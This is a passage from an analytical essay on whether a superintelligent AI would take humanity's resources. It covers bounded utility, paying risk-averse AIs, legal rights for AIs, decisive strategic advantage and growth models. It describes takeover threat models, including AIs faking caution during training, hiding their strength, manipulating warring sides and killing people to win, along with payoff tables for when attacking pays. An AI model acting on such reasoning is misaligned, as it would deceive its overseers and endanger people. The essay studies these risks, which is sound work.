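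Other readers replied that Armstrong had applied the limit to the wrong quantity. An agent that only needs an average of nine paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. If the limit applies to the actual number of paperclips, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing, the agent refuses this gamble. It also has a reason not to turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, which would accept the gamble. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with bounded utility, and that he expects it to count its paperclips obsessively. Both sides seem right, because his argument applies to agents that want more paperclips but tend to stop early, and not to agents for which more paperclips are worth nothing.

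The second kind of agent might still build something dangerous to do its work. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hands everything over to it. A careful agent would have a reason to limit its servant's wants too, since a servant that wanted unlimited metal might melt down the paperclips. An agent that cared only about avoiding effort might not bother to set such limits.

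Developers could penalise an AI in training for doing more than a task needs. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that this would produce only "a surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer and modify itself. They think that pursuing a goal as hard as possible is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pursuing it moderately. They offer no experiment that tests their prediction at anything like that level of ability.

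### A safe share or a gamble on everything

An agent with bounded utility that already has a secure share has little to gain from fighting for the rest. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make use of this by training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them. If an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, it would still prefer a reliable wage to a risky rebellion. They suggest the utility function

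u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. In their main example, α is 0.01. The AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer worth about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility would want 98% of the universe.

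In general, if the AI expects payment with probability q and a successful rebellion with probability p, the offer has to be more than

(1/α) ln[q/(q − p)]

With q at 90% and p still at 50%, $81 is enough. As p approaches q, the price rises without limit, and once p is higher than q, no offer works. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be so sure of winning that no payment would dissuade it. They hope to pay weaker AIs first to help align the stronger ones.

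An agent that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe has no reason to turn itself into a wealth maximiser, however clever it is, because a wealth maximiser would make choices it considers worse. It maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through circular preferences. Its attitude to a gamble also does not depend on how rich it is, though other agents' attitudes may be less stable. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) describes how agents that can run out of resources may become cautious or reckless, depending on their situation and how long the task lasts.

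It is less clear that developers can train an AI to be like this. They can offer it small gambles in training, but not a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high ones. The best methods raised the rate at which it chose the safe, cooperative option from 2% to about 70%. Zhang and colleagues judge that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe, which seems fair, since a single successful rebellion could be disastrous.

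In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave as if they had read a plain-language description of a cautious character. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% under the older methods. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One Gemma model became too cautious, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The experiments measure choices in imaginary situations, and they can't rule out an AI that already has unlimited wants and fakes caution during training, a possibility that Thornley and MacAskill take seriously.

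A related proposal is to leave the AI's preferences as they are and satisfy those that take few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants high scores from whoever grades its work. Developers could give it high scores as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. If this gave the AI 99% of what it could hope for, and it was 90% sure that the developers would keep giving it high scores, it would prefer taking over only if its chance of success were above about 89%.

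The proposal could backfire if the AI also had a more ambitious goal. Once its limited goals were satisfied, the ambitious one might determine what it did next, even if that goal made up only a tenth of its motivation. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards, it mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

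### One exception may be enough

Even if most superintelligences had limited wants, the exceptions might matter more. Yudkowsky remarks that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, don't. If each new superintelligence independently had a 1% chance of unlimited wants, the chance of at least one such agent would be 63% among the first hundred and 99% among the first five hundred.

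The goals of real AI systems would not be independent of one another. A few companies train most of the leading models, and many copies of one model would probably share its goals, so a hundred agents might have only three or four distinct sets of goals. This makes it less likely that any agent would have unlimited wants, but if one did, the other copies of its model probably would too.

Vallstrom (2024) is more hopeful in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. He notes that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, and suggests that advanced AIs would see little point in colonising whole galaxies. He also expects evolution to favour cooperative AIs, since an agent that gains little from extra resources loses little by sharing them. But the evidence about income concerns humans, and the pi machine's returns might not diminish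 in the same way. Natural selection, including among space colonists, could also favour the agents that spread fastest.

Satisfied agents have a reason to defend what they hold against a newcomer with unlimited wants, and together they might be much stronger than it is. They have less reason to defend matter and energy that nobody is using. But if they let the newcomer take these unclaimed resources, it could eventually become too strong for them to stop.

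## Whether a stronger agent would trade with others, ignore them or take what they use

An agent that wants more matter and energy could use what nobody has claimed, buy from its neighbours, or take what they have. Premise 4 is that taking would serve it better than the other two. This is easiest to defend when the agent is a superintelligence and its neighbours are people who can do little to stop it.

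### The abundance objection

Frank Tipler thinks a superintelligence would ignore humanity because space is so rich in resources, and Yudkowsky describes this as a common claim among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. In MIRI's essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $77. Arnault would not miss $77, but a stranger who asked for it would probably get nothing, because Arnault has no reason of his own to send it.

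An agent with a Dyson swarm would have to leave a gap in it for sunlight to reach the Earth. Suppose its utility is the share of the Sun's light that it captures, plus a bonus w if people survive. It scores 1 if it takes all the light. If it leaves the gap, it scores

1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w

so it spares the Earth only if w is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that cared nothing for people would close the gap, however little it gained. An agent that valued human survival a billionth as much as the whole Sun would leave it open.

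The Sun's size helps people here only because the agent measures its light as a share of the total. An agent could instead value every watt equally, as the one in the Bit Universe values its ones. However many stars it owned, it would then spare people only if their survival were worth more to it than the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth.

Asking to keep sunlight that people already have is a more modest request than asking Arnault for a gift, but the difference matters only to an agent that respects existing claims. Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, their survival would not depend on the solar system being large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

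### What it would cost to spare the Earth

An agent that preserved humans would give up more than sunlight. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI could turn the Earth's rock into space probes and boil the oceans to cool its computers. A gap in the swarm would also be awkward to maintain, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. The swarm would give off infrared radiation too, which would overheat the Earth unless the agent aimed it elsewhere.

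The Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, but about half the mass of the four inner planets. An agent that wanted rock and metal before it could take the Sun apart would give up far more than half a billionth of its supply by leaving the Earth alone. The atoms in human bodies matter much less. *Message to Any Future AI*, written to persuade a future AI to preserve humanity, puts their value to the AI at less than one part in ten billion.

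Half the rock in the inner solar system is a lot to an agent with only one star, but very little to one that will eventually have billions of galaxies. The larger agent's main loss from sparing people would be delay, since the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the agent down by more like a month than a year. He estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the agent's resources in total. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains perhaps a trillionth.

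An agent that left people alive would also have to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares expects the agent to find it easier to take people apart than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent police officers for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

Shulman seems right about an agent that already has a large industry. A new superintelligence with few machines could not provide all those guards, and it would face people who still had armies and chip factories. Its reason to disarm them would be strongest at the start, when an attack was most likely to fail. Even then, closing the chip factories might be enough.

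### Comparative advantage

People might also work for the agent in exchange for the sunlight they use. The theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in the early 19th century, explains how someone who is worse at everything can still have something worth selling. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI can each make two things.

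| Energy needed to make one | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| Cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses less energy than the person to make either a hamburger or a video, but it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one. Suppose the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person then gets two hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video using 10 joules instead of 20. Two parties can both gain from a trade like this whenever they differ in how much of one thing they have to give up to make another.

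The calculation assumes that the person keeps the 10,000 joules. If the AI took them, it could make 500 videos. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, while taking would gain it 10,000, so if it would lose only the trade by failing, any chance of success above one in a thousand would make the attempt worthwhile. According to the essay, the AI would try even with one chance in fifty thousand, but that figure seems to leave out the lost trade.

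Comparative advantage does not guarantee the person a living either. The AI will never give more than 20 joules' worth of anything for a video, because it can make one itself for 20 joules. A person who owned no energy and had to buy the 10,000 joules needed to make each video at the market price would lose at least 9,980 joules every time. In this example, people can support themselves by trade only as long as they own an energy supply that the AI could use hundreds of times more efficiently.

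Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. He also notes that when cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work did not always pay for their hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for people, or wages above any particular level.

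*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. Because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, they can specialise, and the owners of AIs will spend some of their profits on things that other people make. The essay concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed. Its argument is much stronger if people own the AIs than if a superintelligence owns itself and has no desire for human company or handmade goods.

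### Could people remain useful?

Some early critics of Omohundro expected trade to make powerful machines behave well. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical. J. Storrs Hall had suggested a year earlier that powerful AIs would behave ethically to gain from trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. They consider it reasonable to assume that it does, unless the machine is much more powerful than all of humanity.

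Others dismiss trade more quickly, saying that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that people would gain a lot if they could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. People could not get these services by robbing ants, which have little besides dirt and crumbs.

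Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or rely on them to remember an agreement. An AI could talk to people, and even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would save the AI a fight. *Comparative advantage and AI* makes the same argument about mosquitoes, that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful. One reply is that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if mosquitoes could bargain.

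Soares raises a harder problem for Grace, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in a person into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without pay. People keep cows partly because they do not yet know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. Grace agrees that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but sees no reason for this to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

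An AI that gained power early might need people for more than niche work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains that countries seldom gain by invading each other, partly because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time to rebuild or bring under control. An AI without enough robots to run power stations and chip factories would have a similar reason to leave the staff in place, but only until it had the robots. Some unequal species form lasting partnerships, which biologists call mutualism. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses these as a model for peace between people and AI, but such a partnership lasts only while each side provides something the other can use.

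### Whether slight concern would be enough

Once people have nothing left to sell, their survival depends on how much the stronger agent cares about them. Christiano argues that it could easily care enough, because sparing people would take so few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and knows of no plausible theory of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that made it.

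Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like human beings, but expects it to prefer an improved version to the people who exist. Similarly, people who decided to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Soares does not think humanity would have survived if such a version replaced it, and most people would probably agree.

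The dispute is partly about which kind of concern for humans a stronger agent is likely to have. An agent that preferred a world with humans only when all else was equal would not protect them, because it would give them up for any additional resources, such as one more galaxy. People need an agent that respects the wishes of those who already exist and is willing to give up a small amount of resources to do so. Humans often show some concern of this kind for weaker creatures, which shows that it is possible. But one species is a small sample, and humans also clear forests when they value the timber more than the animals.

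Greenblatt adds that an AI might keep people alive if aliens or other civilisations would reward it for doing so. He thinks it about 85% likely that a misaligned AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and about 70% likely that it would have such a motive and that the motive would be strong enough to keep industrial growth from killing them. A reader of the same notes put the chance that such an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. These are personal guesses, but they show that the disagreement is mostly about the AI's motives rather than the resources it would need to spare people.

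An AI might fail to act on a slight motive for several reasons. It might be careless, as organisations often are about very small priorities. It might be impatient. An agent that halves the value of anything for each century of delay would lose about 0.06% of everything it hopes for by waiting a month, which is over half a million times Greenblatt's billionth. It might also be racing other AIs. If a month's head start decided which of two rivals got most of the available resources, an agent could lose half of everything by waiting, and only one with a very strong concern for people would wait.

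Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. He also worries about weaker AIs that kill people to make threats or remove opponents, and about AIs that dislike people. He thinks all of these are more likely than the case Soares describes, in which an indifferent AI kills people for their resources. Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because a slight motive to spare them would not stop an AI from killing people if that helped it win.

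*John Clark Levin's Shortform* objects that few takeovers would kill only half of humanity. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would have to exterminate them to end the threat. Levin compares this with plane crashes, which are much more likely to kill nobody or everybody than about half the passengers. His estimates imply that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. He may underestimate how completely a superintelligence could disarm people before they noticed any danger, but an AI that could not do this would have a motive to kill people unrelated to the value of their atoms.

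### The odds of success

A superintelligence that is certain to win has no reason to compromise unless it cares about people or needs them. Shulman considers one that is less certain of winning and has to weigh cooperation against the risk of a failed attack. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 20.

| Chance of success | Expected value of attacking | Gain over cooperating |
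|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 70 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 |
| 15% | 15 | −5 |

A lower chance of success also weakens the AI's motive to attack. At 30% it would still attack, but people could prevent this by making cooperation worth slightly more than 30 to it. At 90% they would have to offer it nearly everything. If nobody can build AIs that are reliably safe, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. Redwood Research acknowledges that satisfying such demands stops working at some point, because there would still be a high risk of AIs vastly more powerful than humanity taking control.

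People's fear of an attack can make cooperation less attractive to the AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, peace cannot be stable, because rational policymakers would foresee the attempt and try to shut the AI down first. An AI that expected this would have even less reason to cooperate. The paper finds that peace can last if the AI would be worse off fighting, but that there is no efficient general way to check whether an AI meets this condition. Policymakers might therefore attack an AI that would have cooperated.

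### Legal rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing these incentives by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Without them, an AI has little reason to trust a promise of payment, because its owner can keep the money, retrain the AI or delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that without these rights, people and misaligned AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

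The table gives invented figures for what each outcome is worth to the AI. People face the same choice with the same figures.

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| AI keeps the peace and can trade | 8 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, the AI gets more by attacking, whether people attack it or leave it alone. If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade for many years, peace becomes worth 8, and the AI no longer gains by attacking people who leave it alone. It still gains by attacking people who are about to attack it, so both sides also need some reason to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein expect little benefit from a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, because it creates no trade.

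The proposal is most promising while neither side could win easily. As the AI becomes more capable, it can seize more at less risk, so its payoff from breaking the agreement (5 in the table) rises. It also needs people less, so its payoff from keeping the agreement (8 in the table) falls. Once the first payoff is larger than the second, the AI has a reason to break the agreement, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike while they still can. Courts would not help unless someone could enforce their rulings against the AI.

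Property would also make AIs richer and might bring that day closer. Forethought's plan to pay risk-averse AIs small sums avoids this problem, because such sums would add little to an AI's power. The sums would also be small enough for people to promise credibly and build up a long record of paying. But the plan works only with AIs that are content with small sums, while Salib and Goldstein hope to make peace attractive even to AIs that want much more.

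Even if every AI obeyed the law, AIs could buy farmland and power stations from anyone willing to sell. People whose work no longer paid for their food would then need some other income, such as rent, shares in AI companies or a tax on what the AIs earned.

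## The advantage of arriving first on Earth

Contracts, courts and the risk of defeat restrain a strong agent only while others are strong enough to enforce the rules or defeat it. Premise 5 is that an agent that arrived early could get so far ahead that nobody else would be strong enough. Whether this could happen on Earth depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leading agent can do in that time.

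### Decisive strategic advantage and singletons

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent with such an advantage might choose not to use it. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use it. One of Grace's readers links this to attitudes to risk. In the 1940s, the United States would probably have declined a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. An AI that wanted billions of galaxies might accept such a gamble, unless it was as risk-averse as the AIs that Thornley and MacAskill hope to train.

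It is also hard to tell who has such an advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Grace's readers disagree about whether it could have conquered the world. One thinks it could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another points out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Domination might be brief, too. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a military coup that holds power for only a few days.

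An agent that used its advantage successfully would become a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach. Some singletons would be almost unnoticeable, because they would guarantee security and otherwise leave people alone.

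A singleton is therefore not always bad for the weak. If people set one up before anyone had a decisive lead, it could prevent arms races and share resources more fairly. But a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. Premise 5 describes only one way this could happen.

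An agent with a lead could become dominant in three main ways. It could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, attack or sabotage its rivals, or grow its economy until everyone else's was negligible. Self-improvement alone is not enough, because a brilliant machine without factories controls very little matter and energy. It would still have to get them by force or economic growth.

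### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements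 as well as a few brilliant insights, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson found a similar pattern in the largest changes in history. The first humans displaced their closest competitors, who could hardly copy or trade with them. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over land and half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed suppliers and customers elsewhere, and other places could copy it. Hanson thinks later pioneers gained less mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. He accepts that an AI in somebody's basement might outcompete the whole world, but considers it unlikely.

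Yudkowsky replied that these precedents lack the most important feature of a self-improving AI. Natural selection produced human brains, and human brains produced science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain, which is much the same as it was in the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could improve its ability to make improvements, so each step would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky argued that the steps need not also become exponentially harder, because natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and their brains do not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each improvement.

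Hanson objected that being able to rewrite yourself does not give you the wisdom to do it well. He also doubted that changes in ways of thinking had caused the main past accelerations. Farming transformed economic growth, for example, but few farmers could write and writing did little to help them farm.

Part of this dispute is easier to judge now. In 2011 Yudkowsky compared AI projects to separate species, because each mostly wrote its own code and used little of what the others had learned. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Hanson expected this kind of copying, but it is weaker evidence about the case Yudkowsky was describing, in which AIs do most of the research themselves.

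In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thinks this is unlikely. He later added that even then the team would produce only a modest share of the world's output, which is now about $100 trillion a year. Budgets have grown since 2014, so the necessary jump is smaller. A project that spent $35 billion a year, about what the New Carlisle data centre cost in total, would have to become about 3,000 times as productive to match the world's output.

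One reader replied that an agent doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal from it or defeat its armies. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it get away with stealing everyone else's. That seems right for a company whose strength people can see, but a superintelligence might hide its strength until it was ready to use it.

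### Keeping innovations secret

A project could also pull ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a model in which each project can publish its innovations or keep them to itself. Suppose ten projects each make ten innovations a year, and nine publish everything and one publishes nothing. After a year, the secretive project can use all 100 innovations, while each of the others can use only 90. After two years, it has 200 and they have 180. Its lead keeps growing, although it does only a tenth of the research. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the lead will grow faster.

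The model depends on the others publishing their work where the leader can see it. If the other nine shared their innovations only with one another, each would have 90 after a year and the secretive project would have 10. Kokotajlo expects such a coalition to be hard to organise, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be a project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is true, but people would have much less to fear from a coalition that included most of the world than from one company or one AI.

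Secrecy also costs money, since a project that sells nothing depends on investors for funding. DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year in 2019 and its parent company kept paying, so Kokotajlo thinks a leading project could survive this way for about five years. This would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, because rivals that sold their technology would soon have far more to invest. A company can partly avoid the problem by selling access to its AI but keeping the code secret, though competitors can then train their own models on the AI's answers.

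Spies could close the gap too. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, and failed. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from a single project. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up spying, which still depends on people infiltrating organisations.

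Kokotajlo uses history to estimate how long a lead would have to be. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the older pace. He thinks there is at least a 30% chance that some project in such a world will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

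The comparison probably overstates the advantage of a short lead. Germany in 1939 had already built tanks and aircraft, while an AI project four months ahead might have excellent weapon designs but too little time to manufacture many weapons.

### Conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo also points out that small, technologically advanced nations have often beaten huge empires. The most striking cases are Spain's conquests of the Aztecs, led by Cortés, and of the Incas, led by Pizarro. One of Grace's readers argues that each time a few hundred men took a large empire without reinforcements from Europe, and that two such conquests can't be a fluke.

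Others answered that the Spaniards brought diseases they were immune to, took rulers hostage and had far more than a few hundred fighters, because many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help too. It might advise one side in a world war, or manipulate several sides, and be in charge by the time the fighting ended.

If this reply is right, the conquests are a better precedent for winning by cunning than for winning by superior weapons. They show that a newcomer can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, if its opponents are divided and some of them think they can use it. To estimate how likely a newcomer is to succeed, we would also have to count the small expeditions that failed. The Aztecs and Incas also had no warning, whereas many people are already worried about AI.

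A superintelligence might also win by making better weapons. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Sabotage could need less equipment than war. If a leading AI could break into its rivals' computers and spoil their training runs, it might extend its lead well beyond a few months. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack first.

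### How growth can widen a lead

An agent that grew fast enough would not need to attack anyone. Suppose two parties have economies of size 6 and 4. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at 1.5 forever. If growth is superexponential, the ratio changes. A simple version makes growth proportional to the square of size:

dY/dt = kY²

where Y is the size of the economy, t is time and k is a constant. An economy twice as large then has twice the percentage growth rate. If it starts at size Y₀, its size at time t is

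Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

| kt | Larger party | Smaller party | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 8.6 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.16 | 150 | 11.1 | 13.5 |

Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite at kt = 1/6, when the smaller one has reached only 12. Physical limits would stop such growth earlier, so the formula can only be right for a while.

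The smaller party reaches every size the larger party has reached after the same delay (1/12 in units of kt), but the larger party grows more and more during that delay. According to Grace, Bostrom makes a similar point about AI projects. A project that starts improving rapidly just after the leader does could still be far weaker when the leader becomes superintelligent.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

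Davidson applies this reasoning to countries. The world economy has been doubling about every 30 years. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on building more of them. Those would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. Suppose the leader has an economy of size 4 and two other countries have 3 each. If those two trade freely, they grow like a single economy of size 6, and the table applies in reverse, with the leader at 10 when the other two have reached 60. A country therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the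 Industrial Revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from a quarter, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be a little over 70%.

No country makes everything it needs, and computer chips alone depend on suppliers all over the world. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still produce more than half of the world's output, and if its output was doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

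Davidson finds the objection from copying more convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. To prevent other countries from catching up this way, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services, chips and robots abroad, although those sales would make it richer. Most of the world's factories and workers are also in other countries. American AIs might earn the most by telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany.

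Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an alliance led by the United States that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry that a majority of them would later do the same to the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this within an alliance, and a government could prevent it within a country.

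A single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, but it would start much smaller. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion worth of machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth by then. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI first matched human abilities. He now thinks it more plausible, since AI software might improve a lot before the company started building.

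The main obstacle Davidson describes would be smaller for a superintelligence acting on its own behalf. Unlike American companies, a million copies with the same goal would not compete to sell their secrets. But this requires the copies to act together, and Grace points out that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own aims. A superintelligence would also own nothing at first. Before it could outgrow the world, it would have to gain control of a large economy, perhaps by persuading its owners that they were the ones getting ahead.

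### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the forces that widen a lead together with those that close it. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If hardware is plentiful, the gap in quality, x, and the gap in use, z, then change according to two equations:

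dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + cz

The numbers a and c measure how each gap would change on its own, and are negative if copying tends to close the gap. β measures how much the AI improves when it is used more widely, for example because use provides data, and ρ measures how much use increases when the AI improves. When a and c are both negative, the lead erodes if ac is greater than βρ and grows if ac is smaller.

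Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so that a and c are −0.2 and ac is 0.04. If β and ρ are 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than ac, and two equal gaps would shrink at 10% a year. If β and ρ are 0.9, βρ is 0.81, which is more than ac, and the same gaps would grow at 70% a year, even though copying works as well as before. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so when a gap doubles, a lead of three to one becomes a lead of nine to one.

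A shortage of hardware slows the leader, because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader is also richer and can spend its extra income on hardware, so the shortage may hurt the follower more. A lead can also grow because better AI speeds up AI research. In the model, this makes *a* positive, and the gap in quality then widens by itself.

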